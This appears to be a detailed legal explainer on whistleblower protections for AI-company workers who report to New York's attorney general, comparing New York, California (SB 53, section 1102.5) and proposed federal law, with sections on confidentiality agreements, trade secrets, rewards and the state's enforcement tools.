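|---|---|---|
| Who could report | Employees, company officers, and contractors and unpaid advisers working on critical risks | Employees, former employees and individual contractors |
| What they could report | An unreasonable or substantial risk of critical harm, even if the company obeyed the law | A suspected breach of any law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety |
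| Whether the employer must hear first | No | Yes, before a report to a public body, with five exceptions |
| Who could sue | The worker, for a temporary court order; the attorney general, for penalties | The worker |
| Money for the worker | Up to $10,000 per violation | Lost pay, legal costs and possibly punitive damages |

Section 740 is in most respects the better law for a staff engineer who has found a specific problem. It covers ordinary illegality as well as catastrophe, and she could recover far more than $10,000. The bill would have done more for an unpaid adviser, a contractor's employee who reported the developer that hired the contractor, or someone who wanted to go to James without alerting her manager. The researcher with a general fear of catastrophe might also have had a better chance under the bill, which did not require the risk to be specific, though she would still have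 needed reasonable cause to believe that her company's activities posed it.

The original bill would also have let James sue a developer for punishing a worker who came to her, but the removal left her no such claim under the RAISE Act, which she will enforce from January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Duties and obligations* (2026) confirms that the act leaves existing rights intact, so Section 740 applies to AI workers as it does to everyone else. California kept whistleblower protections in its own AI safety law, SB 53, and most major developers are based there.

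## Workers outside New York

An engineer in San Francisco or London can open the portal, and the reports of the alert mention no rule that a whistleblower must live or work in New York. The investigation depends on the company's link to the state. James enforces New York law, so a complaint is most useful to her if the company has customers there or holds New Yorkers' private data. The largest AI developers sell to New Yorkers, and a false statement written in California may break New York law if it misleads customers in New York. A complaint about a Californian start-up with no business in the state would probably end up with another agency or go uninvestigated.

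Whether James can use a complaint tells the worker nothing about her own safety. That depends mostly on where she works.

### How far Section 740 reaches

Section 740's definitions of "employee" and "employer", in the text credited to the New York State Senate, do not mention any place. Courts presume that a state's statute applies only inside that state unless the legislature wrote otherwise, so the omission counts against a worker in California.

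*Dittes v. ChargeAfter USA, Inc*, a case in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, is a typical example. A sales director worked from Oklahoma for a company with an office in New York City. One of her supervisors lived in New York, and she had travelled there once or twice. When the company fired her, she sued under the New York Labor Law's sections on equal pay and on retaliation against workers who complain of labour violations. The judge dismissed both claims because she had not worked in the state, quoting an earlier ruling that the "crucial issue" is "where the employee is laboring".

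State appeals courts apply the same rule. In *Rodriguez v. KGA Inc* (2017), the New York Appellate Division rejected wage claims for work done exclusively outside New York. A later ruling, published by FindLaw, rejected a Texas resident's retaliation claim because he had done almost all of his work outside New York. None of these cases concerned Section 740, which is in a different article of the Labor Law. But the judges relied on the absence of wording that extended the law beyond New York, and Section 740's definitions also lack such wording.

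The closest case on Section 740 itself is *Pickering v. Teladoc Health Inc* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware. Joseph Pickering assessed risks for Teladoc, a telehealth company, from his home in Delaware and occasionally traveled to its New York office. He told the company's ethics hotline that an executive had ordered him to make a risk assessment look better. By his account, Teladoc laid him off minutes after telling him that its investigation had not supported his complaint. He sued under the whistleblower laws of both states.

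Teladoc argued that the court had no jurisdiction over Pickering's New York claim because he had worked elsewhere. The magistrate judge disagreed, reasoning that the court could hear the claim wherever he had worked, though the location affects whether it can succeed. The ruling offers little help to remote workers, because the judge also took the statute's "lack of extraterritorial application" as a given. The judge recommended letting Pickering's whistleblower claim go ahead under the law of Delaware, where he had worked.

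The rule is more favorable to someone who works in New York for a company run from elsewhere. In *Kovacs v AudioEye, Inc* (New York Supreme Court, 2025), New York resident David Kovacs brought a Section 740 claim against his employer and its chairman, who lived in Texas. The judge held that the chairman could be sued in New York because he had regularly phoned and emailed an employee he knew to be there. The claim still failed because Kovacs, who had asked human resources for "an extremely confidential conversation", did not allege that he had ever told anyone what the suspected scheme was. An engineer in an AI company's New York office could lose for the same reason if she only hints at a problem.

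Workers who split their time between offices in New York and another state have some room to argue that New York law covers them, because the rulings concern work done "exclusively" or "almost exclusively" outside New York. Section 740, as published in FindLaw's *New York Consolidated Laws, Labor Law*, preserves a worker's rights under other laws, so she could plead New York's statute alongside California's.

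Researchers abroad have a weaker case. Pospis Law (2021) describes a New York appeals court's dismissal of harassment and retaliation claims by an employee who lived and worked in Montreal. She had sued under New York's human rights laws. Under those laws, courts ask where the worker felt the harm, so the case is only an analogy. Still, a researcher in London would probably fare no better under Section 740. She would have to rely on British law, which may or may not protect a report to an American state official.

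### California's general statute

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code is the most relevant law for most of the people James would like to hear from. It applies to almost every employer in the state and to reports of violations of almost any law, according to Smith's (2026) legal guide, *California Labor Code section 1102.5*. It also protects an employee who refuses to do something illegal.

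An employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the information shows a violation. She can report it to a government or law enforcement agency, to someone with authority over her, or to a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the law and AI research group LawAI, notes that she can choose whether to report inside or outside the company. She therefore has a better chance of staying anonymous than a worker in New York, who would usually have to tell a supervisor first.

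In other ways, a California worker has less protection than a New Yorker. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code does not cover contractors, whom AI companies often hire for safety evaluations and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). It also does not cover reports of dangerous but legal conduct.

### What SB 53 added

SB 53 filled part of this gap at the start of 2026. It protects some employees of frontier developers who report dangers even if nobody has broken the law.

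Those employees, called covered employees in the statute, are the ones "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A critical safety incident can be harm from a catastrophic risk, a theft of model weights that leads to injury or loss of property, or a loss of control that kills or injures someone. A model deceiving its developer also counts if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

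LawAI points out that a broad reading of "responsible for" would cover anyone who works on information security, since they protect the model weights. A narrow reading would cover only part of the safety team. Courts may eventually settle the question, but for now an engineer has to guess whether she is covered before she reports. Someone in Jacob Coxon's former job, building models rather than assessing their risks, could not be confident of being covered.

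The danger must also be a catastrophic risk, which Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

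LawAI objects that a danger to 49 people would not qualify, and neither would hundreds of deaths spread over separate incidents or a cyberattack of any size that a human directed. An engineer who finds a flaw in a model can rarely estimate how many people it might kill, and Section 740 does not require her to.

A covered employee can also report a breach of SB 53 itself. The law requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and bars them from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The statute, as published by FindLaw, protects reports to "the Attorney General", a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee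 with authority to deal with the issue. LawAI notes that the law does not explicitly protect warnings to the public, even in an emergency, so a post on X would be as risky in California as in New York.

Large frontier developers must also give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. The company must update an employee who reports every month on its investigation and the actions it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any the employee has accused.

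An employee may use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a problem, but SB 53 protects her from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. If she reports a sincere worry with little evidence and the company identifies her, she may have no claim under SB 53. LawAI adds that the law does not explicitly forbid the company from trying to identify her.

California gives a worker more help in court. She must show that her report probably contributed to the company's decision to punish her. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons. This could matter a great deal, because employers nearly always give another reason. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January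 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said that she had discriminated against a male employee and that her objections had nothing to do with the firing. She denies the accusation. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but SB 53's rule would place more of the risk of that uncertainty on the company.

A judge can also grant a temporary order while the case is under way, and must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other employees into silence. An appeal does not suspend the order. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, a small sum for a company with $500 million in revenue.

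### Whether SB 53 leaves most workers out

In August 2025, *Stopping AI Harm Starts with Protecting Whistleblowers* (Cortese, Hong and Lin, 2025) described California's SB 53 as protecting "employees" who report catastrophic risks, with no mention of a narrower group. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill in September. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. In *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), two whistleblower lawyers complained that the law does not protect most people who work at AI companies.

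Section 1102.5 still protects most employees outside the group covered by SB 53. SB 53 expressly preserves that protection, including when these employees report a breach of SB 53 itself. Because SB 53 made more things illegal, section 1102.5 now protects more reports. If a company publishes a false account of how it manages catastrophic risk, any employee with reasonable cause to believe the account is false is protected when reporting it to the authorities, whatever their job. LawAI considers this a real gain because no law previously protected employees who corrected such statements.

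The critics are right that employees outside the covered group have no protection under either statute when they report a danger that breaks no law. Contractors have no protection for any kind of report unless a court treats them as employees. The critics overstate the problem, however, if they mean that most employees have no protection.

### Reporting to another state's attorney general

SB 53 almost certainly does not protect a report made only to James. In a California statute, "the Attorney General" naturally means California's attorney general, and a New York official is not a federal authority.

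Section 1102.5 is more promising. Its phrase "a government or law enforcement agency" is not limited to California, and James's office is a law enforcement agency in any ordinary sense. An employer could argue that California's legislators meant only agencies with power over its conduct in California, and that a breach of New York law is not the kind of violation they meant. No court seems to have decided either point. The worker has the stronger argument from the text, but she would have to pay for litigation to test it.

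### The federal bill

A federal law could make a worker's location much less important. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate on May 15, 2025, with co-sponsors from both parties. The bill went to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions the same day. Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 1792*, showed no further action as of June 2026, and only one of the committee's 23 members had co-sponsored the bill. In August, Sayidali and colleagues still described federal protection as something Congress might pass.

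The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* announced that 22 groups had written to the labour committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, to back the bill. But Congress has had the bill since May 2025, and unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The bill would help contractors most, because it would give them the same protection as employees. According to an article by lawyers in Bloomberg Government, it covers reports made inside or outside the company about violations of federal rules, about a failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, and about security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology. It sets no minimum number of deaths for a danger to qualify. A worker who won her case could get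 her job back, with back pay, damages and legal fees, and the bill would override secrecy and arbitration agreements that limit these protections.

For now, federal protection is patchy. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act may protect employees of publicly traded companies who report securities fraud. This protection is more useful to workers at Google, whose parent company is publicly traded, than to those at OpenAI, which put off going public in 2026.

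### An engineer in San Francisco reports to New York

Suppose an engineer works in San Francisco for a large frontier developer with many customers in New York. The company's published safety framework describes a security test it runs on every new model. She knows the company skipped the test on its latest model and told customers it had run it. She reports this to James through the portal, and the company identifies her as the source and fires her.

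James can use the complaint, because the company may have deceived New Yorkers. But the engineer would probably lose a suit under Section 740, because she worked in California. A few trips to the New York office would not change that.

The worker's best claim is under section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code. The company has broken its own framework, which SB 53 already forbids, and has probably misled its customers. She did not have to warn her manager. The weak point is that she reported only to New York Attorney General Letitia James, and the company's lawyers would attack that first.

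She could have avoided most of this trouble by also sending the complaint to California's attorney general and describing the conduct as a breach of California law. Section 1102.5 clearly protects such a report, and she would need to show only that it contributed to her dismissal. The drawback, LawAI notes, is that California's law does not require its official channels to offer whistleblowers anonymity or confidentiality. The anonymity of New York's portal may be why she chose it.

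She would have much less protection if the framework never promised the test and nobody lied about it, because she would then be reporting a danger rather than a crime. If she is a covered employee and the danger is catastrophic as SB 53 defines it, she should report it to California's attorney general, because telling only James would probably leave her unprotected. If she is not a covered employee, California law would not protect her. A colleague at the company's New York office who sent James the same complaint after raising it with a supervisor would have a reasonable claim to protection under Section 740.

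## Secrecy agreements, trade secrets and rewards

The engineer in San Francisco, like nearly everyone who works at an AI company, has probably signed a confidentiality agreement, so she has more to worry about than losing her job. The agreement may cover everything the company hasn't published, including the test records that James would want to see. She can usually still report what she knows, but she has to be careful about which documents she sends and to whom.

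### Trade secrets

A trade secret is information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret and that is valuable because competitors don't have it. An AI company's training methods would normally qualify, and some of its safety test results might too. A company can sue a person who discloses its trade secrets, and prosecutors can bring charges in serious cases.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people from liability under federal and state trade secret law when they disclose a secret in confidence to a federal, state or local government official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The protection covers contractors as well as employees. Because James's staff are state officials, it applies to disclosures made to them wherever the worker lives, so it covers the San Francisco engineer even though Section 740 probably doesn't.

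Federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets covers only reports of a suspected "violation of law". An engineer in New York who reports a dangerous but lawful release may therefore keep her job under Section 740 and still have no federal immunity for the trade secrets in her complaint. She would do better to describe the danger in general terms and tell the state's lawyers which records to demand.

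The disclosure must also be confidential. A complaint through the portal should meet this condition, but a post on X would not. The immunity covers only the disclosure, so an engineer who breaks into a colleague's account to find evidence remains liable for the break-in.

A company can still sue a worker and make her prove that she qualifies for the immunity, so she may have to pay for a legal defense even if she wins. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company sued an employee who had taken documents and given them to his lawyer. He asked a federal judge in Massachusetts to dismiss the case because of the immunity. The judge refused because nothing yet showed what the documents contained or whether the employee had taken them only to report a violation.

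Employers have to mention the immunity in confidentiality agreements, or refer in them to a policy that explains it. An employer that does neither cannot collect extra damages or legal fees from that worker in a federal trade secret case. Workers can look for the notice in their own contracts.

### Contracts that block reports to government

The federal immunity applies to trade secret claims but does not mention breach of contract, so a company could still sue the engineer for breaking her confidentiality agreement. American courts often refuse to enforce such agreements against people who report wrongdoing to the authorities, because the public has an interest in hearing about it. But judges weigh that interest against the company's case by case, so a worker can't predict the result.

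New York statutes address only part of the problem. Under the state's General Obligations Law, an employment contract can bar a worker from disclosing facts about future discrimination claims only if it states that she may still speak to law enforcement and certain agencies. Section 740 forbids retaliation but doesn't mention confidentiality agreements.

California goes further. Section 1102.5 of its Labor Code forbids employers to adopt or enforce a policy that prevents employees from reporting suspected violations to a government agency. SB 53 also forbids frontier developers to use contracts that stop covered employees from making the reports it protects. The San Francisco engineer could rely on section 1102.5, but the company might argue that a New York office is the wrong agency, as it might about her dismissal.

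Since 2011 a federal rule has also forbidden anyone to impede a person from reporting a possible securities violation to the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets. Threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement for that purpose counts as impeding. In 2015 the engineering company KBR paid $130,000 because it had warned witnesses in internal investigations not to discuss the matter without permission from its legal department, although the SEC knew of no employee whom the warning had silenced. The rule is strong, but it protects conversations with the SEC, not with James.

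Senator Grassley's stalled bill would override secrecy agreements. It would protect workers who report a possible violation in good faith, according to *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* (Luskin, 2025).

### OpenAI's exit agreements

A dispute at OpenAI made these contracts a public issue in 2024. That May, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, the shares they had already earned, which for many were worth more than everything else they owned.

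Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign. He expected to give up equity that made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in response that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he hadn't known about the provision and that he was embarrassed by it. Piper then published company documents, some signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI broad power over former employees' equity. His signature doesn't prove that he had read the provision. But the threat could keep people quiet even if the company never carried it out, and few of them could have known that it hadn't.

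Within days, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity and released most of them from their promise not to criticise the company. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements had also required employees to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities, and to waive any reward for doing so. OpenAI replied that its policies protected employees' right to make such disclosures and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms from its exit papers.

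When Jacob Coxon attacked both of his former employers in September 2026, he still held equity in OpenAI, as Mills reported. Under OpenAI's old terms, he might have had to choose between keeping the shares and publishing the posts. OpenAI had stopped restricting former employees' criticism, but they still had to protect its confidential information. A former researcher may call the company reckless and still have to keep the details of a particular training run confidential, unless a whistleblower law lets her report them.

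### Privileged documents and copying too much

Lawyer-client privilege can cover some of a company's most revealing documents. It protects the confidentiality of communications in which a client seeks or receives legal advice. The privilege belongs to the company, so an engineer cannot waive it by forwarding a memo. If she sends James a lawyer's analysis of whether to disclose an incident, James's office may have to bring in separate lawyers to screen the engineer's files, and the company may ask a judge to exclude the evidence or remove the lawyers who read it from the case.

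Privilege protects what people told the lawyer, but not the underlying facts. The engineer can report that the company skipped the test, that she told her manager and that customers received a false statement, even if the company's lawyers later discussed all three. Privilege also has an exception for advice that a client uses to commit a crime or fraud, but she should let a lawyer decide whether it applies.

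In-house lawyers face tighter limits on what they can disclose. In 2013, a federal appeals court in New York upheld the dismissal of a fraud suit against Quest Diagnostics, a medical testing company, because a former general counsel behind the suit had revealed more of a client's confidences than necessary. The court did not decide that the alleged fraud was lawful.

Engineers can make the same mistake by copying too much. Mary Cafasso, who worked for the defence contractor General Dynamics C4 Systems, suspected fraud and copied almost 11 gigabytes of company files, or tens of thousands of pages. They included privileged messages and technical secrets that had nothing to do with her accusation. The federal appeals court that covers California held in 2011 that she had broken her confidentiality agreement. The judges saw some merit in a public-policy exception for whistleblowers, but said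 it would not cover copying on this scale.

New York's False Claims Act, which deals with fraud against state and local government, offers workers unusual help. It protects a worker from retaliation for obtaining documents and passing them to the authorities, even if this breaks her contract, provided that her sole purpose is to stop violations of the act. An engineer could use this provision if she had evidence that a developer cheated a state agency, but not if it cheated only private customers.

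To report the skipped security test, the engineer should need only the published promise to run it, the record showing that nobody did, and the message telling customers otherwise. She has no reason to copy source code, users' conversations or model weights. Copying code can itself be a crime. In 2018, New York's highest court upheld the conviction of Sergey Aleynikov, a former Goldman Sachs programmer who had uploaded the bank's trading code to an outside server. Although he was not a whistleblower, a worker who took a developer's training code "just in case" would have trouble explaining how her conduct differed from his.

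### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed

The protections for a worker who speaks to an outside safety group instead of the government are less clear. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported on October 2 that OpenAI had dismissed three researchers after an internal investigation, and that some material may have gone to an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI gave its own account on October 9, after the researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, published a letter to the company's safety oversight groups.

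OpenAI said the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and called this a "breach of trust". It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. The company gave no further details, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), which carried an Associated Press report.

The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak wrote that the company told him it had dismissed him over the way he communicated with METR, the evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said he had received no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to preserve the ability to monitor AI. The letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.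 The three feared that the company's statements about their dismissals had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. An employee whose job is to talk to METR can still tell it something he was not allowed to share, and a company can enforce a genuine rule more strictly against people it finds inconvenient. To judge, an outsider would need to see the policy, the material and how OpenAI treated similar breaches by other staff. OpenAI may have good reasons to keep personnel matters private, but its silence leaves other employees unsure what they may share.

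METR is a private nonprofit, so neither Section 740 nor California's section 1102.5 clearly protects what a worker tells it. The federal trade secret immunity covers only disclosures to an official or a lawyer. A disclosure can be made to an official "indirectly", so a worker who gave METR a document to pass on to a regulator might qualify, but one who was just helping METR write a report for publication probably wouldn't.

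This difference exists because an official who receives a complaint has public duties and can compel the company to produce records, and the worker's right to approach that official does not depend on her employer. METR had access because OpenAI granted it, so OpenAI could set conditions on what METR's staff shared. The argument for treating evaluators more like officials is that they may understand a training log far better than a state lawyer would, and that an evaluator who has promised secrecy does a company much less harm than a competitor with the same information. Legislators have not yet accepted that argument.

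The legal position would be clearer if any of the three had also reported a suspected violation to James or to California's attorney general, but the published accounts mention no such report. Their best retaliation claim would probably rest on warnings they gave inside OpenAI before it fired them, if those warnings concerned a breach of law or, for covered employees under SB 53, a catastrophic danger. More employees may face this problem, because OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to admit more outside evaluators, and their staff will have to decide what they can tell those evaluators.

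### Whether a complaint can earn a reward

Filing a complaint through the portal does not by itself earn a worker a reward from the state.

To seek a reward under New York's False Claims Act, a whistleblower has to file a lawsuit on the government's behalf and give her evidence to the attorney general. The court keeps the lawsuit under seal at first. The state can then take over the case or let the whistleblower pursue it alone. A company that loses generally pays three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. The whistleblower usually receives 15% to 25% of the money recovered if the state takes over, and 25% to 30% if it doesn't.

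A whistleblower received about $62.7 million after the phone company Sprint agreed in 2018 to pay $330 million to settle a case about unpaid New York sales tax. New York's False Claims Act, unlike the federal one, covers large tax frauds.

But the government must have lost money. If a developer sold a chatbot to a state agency and falsely certified that it had passed a security test, an engineer who knew the truth might have a case. She would get nothing under this act if the developer had told the same lie to a bank, however dangerous the chatbot was. If she only reports the fraud through the portal and a colleague sues over it first, the colleague's suit will normally prevent her from bringing her own.

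Congress created the SEC's whistleblower programme in 2010 to reward people who give the agency original information about securities violations, such as false statements to investors. It pays them 10% to 30% of the money collected in cases where the penalties exceed $1 million. Whistleblowers don't file a lawsuit or control the case, so they receive no reward if the SEC doesn't act. They can remain anonymous if a lawyer submits the tip for them. The ban on securities fraud also applies to private companies that raise money from investors, as AI developers do on a very large scale.

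A worker who has already gone to James can still apply for an SEC award. If she sends the SEC the same information within 120 days, the agency treats it as received on the day she told James, which protects her place if someone else reports the fraud in between. But she will not receive a share of what James recovers in a civil suit, because the SEC counts a state attorney general's case towards an award only if it is criminal.

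In 2015 Eric Schneiderman, then New York's attorney general, proposed a similar programme to pay people who reported financial fraud to his office, but the Legislature did not pass his bill.

### The City Council's proposal

New York City may become the first place to pay specifically for information about AI companies. On September 25, eight days after the press reported James's alert, City Council Speaker Julie Menin unveiled a package of AI bills that included payments to whistleblowers (Gioino, 2026, *New York City writes bill to rein in AI*). WNYC's *The NYC Council is tackling AI* described the payments as a pilot of a "first-in-the-nation" incentive programme.

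All 51 council members could take part in the October 5 hearing, an arrangement the Council had not used since 2022. The hearing lasted just over ten hours and had 106 speakers, according to BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts*. The Council had invited the chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, SpaceXAI and Meta. Four of the companies sent other staff, while SpaceXAI was not expected to send anyone. *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) lists Coxon, Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, among the whistleblowers. Menin also invited other current and former employees to come forward, openly or in confidence, so the Council became a second public body in New York seeking much the same information as James.

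The former employees described a reckless culture in which companies raced to build technology they did not know how to control. Coxon testified that he thought humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI. Menin asked the companies' representatives to estimate the probability of the worst case. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI answered that she didn't know, and that a 1% chance of catastrophe would be as unacceptable as 20%. Izaguirre reported that Menin called the answer "flippant at best". The exchange got attention, but probability estimates and descriptions of company culture are not the kind of evidence that leads to a fine.

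The proposal would give whistleblowers a share of the fines recovered from AI companies that break the law. Another bill in the package of ten would forbid businesses to sell or deploy an AI system in the city unless a third party had validated it and a human could switch it off. If the Council passed both, an engineer who knew that a company had faked its validation could presumably earn money by reporting it. Reporting a danger that broke no law would still earn nothing, because there would be no fine to share. A city programme also probably would not cover penalties that James wins for the state.

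The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, opposed Introductions 2600 and 2605, which together would reward whistleblowers and let private citizens sue AI companies. It argued in its testimony, *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals* (Tomkowitz, 2026), that the bills could encourage speculative litigation and raise costs without improving safety. The Chamber supported protection for employees and contractors who report genuine public safety concerns in good faith. The bills were still pending when it posted the testimony on October 26.

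### Whether rewards produce useful reports

The best-known evidence on rewards comes from corporate fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees brought 41% of the health-care cases to light, but only 14% of those in other industries. Health-care workers can often sue for a reward because the government pays so many medical bills. Health care also differs from other industries in other ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, the whistleblower was dismissed, resigned under pressure or ended up with significantly different duties, which helps to explain why people might want compensation.

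Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos came closer to isolating the effect of money in a 2021 study of False Claims Act cases. Federal appeals courts had interpreted the act differently, which made rewards easier to win in some parts of the country than in others. Stronger incentives led to more lawsuits, longer government investigations and a larger share of cases ending in a settlement. The last two results suggest that the extra suits were not mostly frivolous.

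Good reports can be worth much more than the fines they produce. Jetson Leder-Luis studied four sets of whistleblower cases about Medicare, the federal health programme for older Americans, and compared spending on the disputed treatments with an estimate of what it would have been without the cases. Settlements of $1.9 billion were followed by about $19 billion in savings over five years. He studied only successful cases, so the typical complaint surely achieves far less.

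In 2014, the Bank of England and Britain's financial regulator reviewed the American reward programmes and advised against copying them, because they found no empirical proof that rewards increased the number or quality of reports to regulators. The later research weakens that objection but doesn't answer their concern about cost. The SEC received about 3,000 tips in its programme's first full year and almost 25,000 in 2024, though two people sent more than 14,000 of the 2024 tips. An office with only a few lawyers who understand AI could lose a lot of time to submissions like these.

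Rewards can also discourage people from reporting. Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel gave more than 2,000 American employees hypothetical cases of misconduct and varied the legal incentives to report it. When people found the misconduct deeply unethical, a reward added little and a small one could make them less willing to report, apparently because it made a moral act look like a transaction. Survey answers may not predict what people do when their own jobs are at risk. But many of the AI workers who have spoken out believe that lives are at stake, and Kokotajlo was ready to give up most of his family's wealth to keep his freedom to speak. For people like him, protection from a lawsuit may matter more than a share of a fine. A reward would be more likely to sway a colleague with a mortgage who has seen a false statement to customers but does not fear a catastrophe.

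## Laws the attorney general can already enforce against AI developers

A complaint that reaches James before January 2027 has to fit laws that legislators wrote without AI development in mind. An engineer's report that their company skipped a security test and told customers it had run one would fit fairly easily, because New York has long had laws against deceiving customers. If the engineer reported only that skipping the test was reckless, the state's lawyers would find it much harder to apply an existing law.

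### From a tip to a lawsuit

The lawyers first check whether the complaint is credible, whether the conduct would break a law the office enforces, and whether it has enough to do with New York. If the complaint is about an AI company, this review may now fall to the ASSET Unit, which James announced in November, according to *New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats* (2026).

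If a complaint looks promising, the attorney general's office can subpoena records and testimony. Section 63 of the Executive Law, reproduced in the New York State Senate's *General duties* (2025), allows this before and during a fraud suit. A company can ask a judge to cancel or narrow the subpoena. New York courts generally enforce a subpoena if the office has authority over the subject, seeks relevant records and has some factual basis for asking, which a detailed complaint can supply.

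Once the lawyers have the records, they usually talk to the company. It may persuade them that nothing illegal happened, or it may settle. One form of settlement is an "assurance of discontinuance", in which the company promises to stop a practice and the state doesn't sue. The engineer's employer might promise to run the test on every new model and correct what it told customers. If it breaks the promise, the breach counts as initial proof that it violated the underlying law, and the company has to rebut that proof. James can't freely direct settlement money to a recipient such as an AI safety institute. Section 63 bars state officials from agreeing to terms that let anyone choose how to spend the money, with exceptions such as compensation for people the company harmed.

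If the talks fail, the office can bring an ordinary lawsuit or a special proceeding, a faster kind of case that a judge can often decide from documents alone. Hinshaw & Culbertson's *Governor Hochul Signs New York FAIR Business Practices Act* notes that the office could already use special proceedings for business fraud and can now also use them under consumer law. A special proceeding favours the state when the evidence is a published promise and an internal record that contradicts it, but helps much less when experts disagree about whether a model was dangerous.

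### Repeated fraud or illegality

James's most flexible law is section 63(12) of the Executive Law, which dates from 1956. It was obscure until she used it against Donald Trump, as Allen and Vacco pointed out in *Understanding New York Executive Law § 63 (12)* (2024). It applies to anyone who engages in repeated or persistent fraud or illegality in business.

"Fraud" has an unusually broad meaning here that includes deception, misrepresentation, concealment and false promises. Courts have generally not required the state to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that a customer relied on the statement. In the engineer's case, James would need to show only that the company told customers it had run the test when it had not, and that the statement tended to mislead them. The company might have broken the law even if the executive who made the statement honestly believed the test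 had taken place.

The state must show more than one isolated act. In 1975 a judge threw out a case because the state's papers mentioned only one transaction, over a German helmet, according to Counsel Stack's *State v. Mohawk Arms Inc* (1975). But the current definition of "repeated" includes conduct that affects more than one person, so one false statement to thousands of customers should be enough. The state also doesn't have to prove that a high percentage of a company's dealings were violations, according to a later ruling against an equipment-leasing company, excerpted in vLex's *State v. Princess Prestige*.

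The word "illegal" in the section also lets James enforce other laws, including local ones. In one petition published by the New York State Courts, the state relied partly on the Poughkeepsie city code when it asked a judge to ban a towing operator from the business until he filed a $100,000 bond. James might similarly ask a judge to stop a developer from testing its agents until it had secured the test environment, though a judge would surely be more reluctant to restrict OpenAI than a towing operator.

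A judge can order the company to stop, return customers' money and pay damages. The section does not itself authorize fines, which is one reason the state's lawyers often add a claim under consumer law.

### Deceptive, unfair and abusive practices

New York's main consumer protection law, section 349 of the General Business Law, used to forbid only deceptive practices. Since February 17, 2026, the FAIR Business Practices Act has extended it to unfair and abusive practices. Skadden's *Businesses Beware* (2026) advises companies that serve New Yorkers to review their use of AI in light of the change.

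The new wording, in the New York State Senate's *Deceptive acts and practices unlawful* (2025), defines a practice as unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that people can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Intent is not part of the definition. A practice is abusive if it materially interferes with a person's ability to understand a product's terms, or takes unreasonable advantage of someone in certain ways, such as exploiting a customer's ignorance of a product's material risks. If a developer sold households agents that it knew often ignored instructions, and the households didn't know this, it might be committing an abusive practice even without making a false statement.

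New York courts have long held that section 349 covers only "consumer-oriented" conduct, meaning conduct that affects consumers at large. The FAIR Act as the Legislature first passed it would have exempted the attorney general from this limit and also counted injuries to businesses. Hochul signed it on the understanding that lawmakers would remove both changes. They did so in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which she signed on March 27, as Cubita and Turetsky explain in *Governor Hochul Signs Chapter Amendment* (2026). Older guides, including Orrick's *State Attorney General Update* (2026) from January, still describe the limit as gone.

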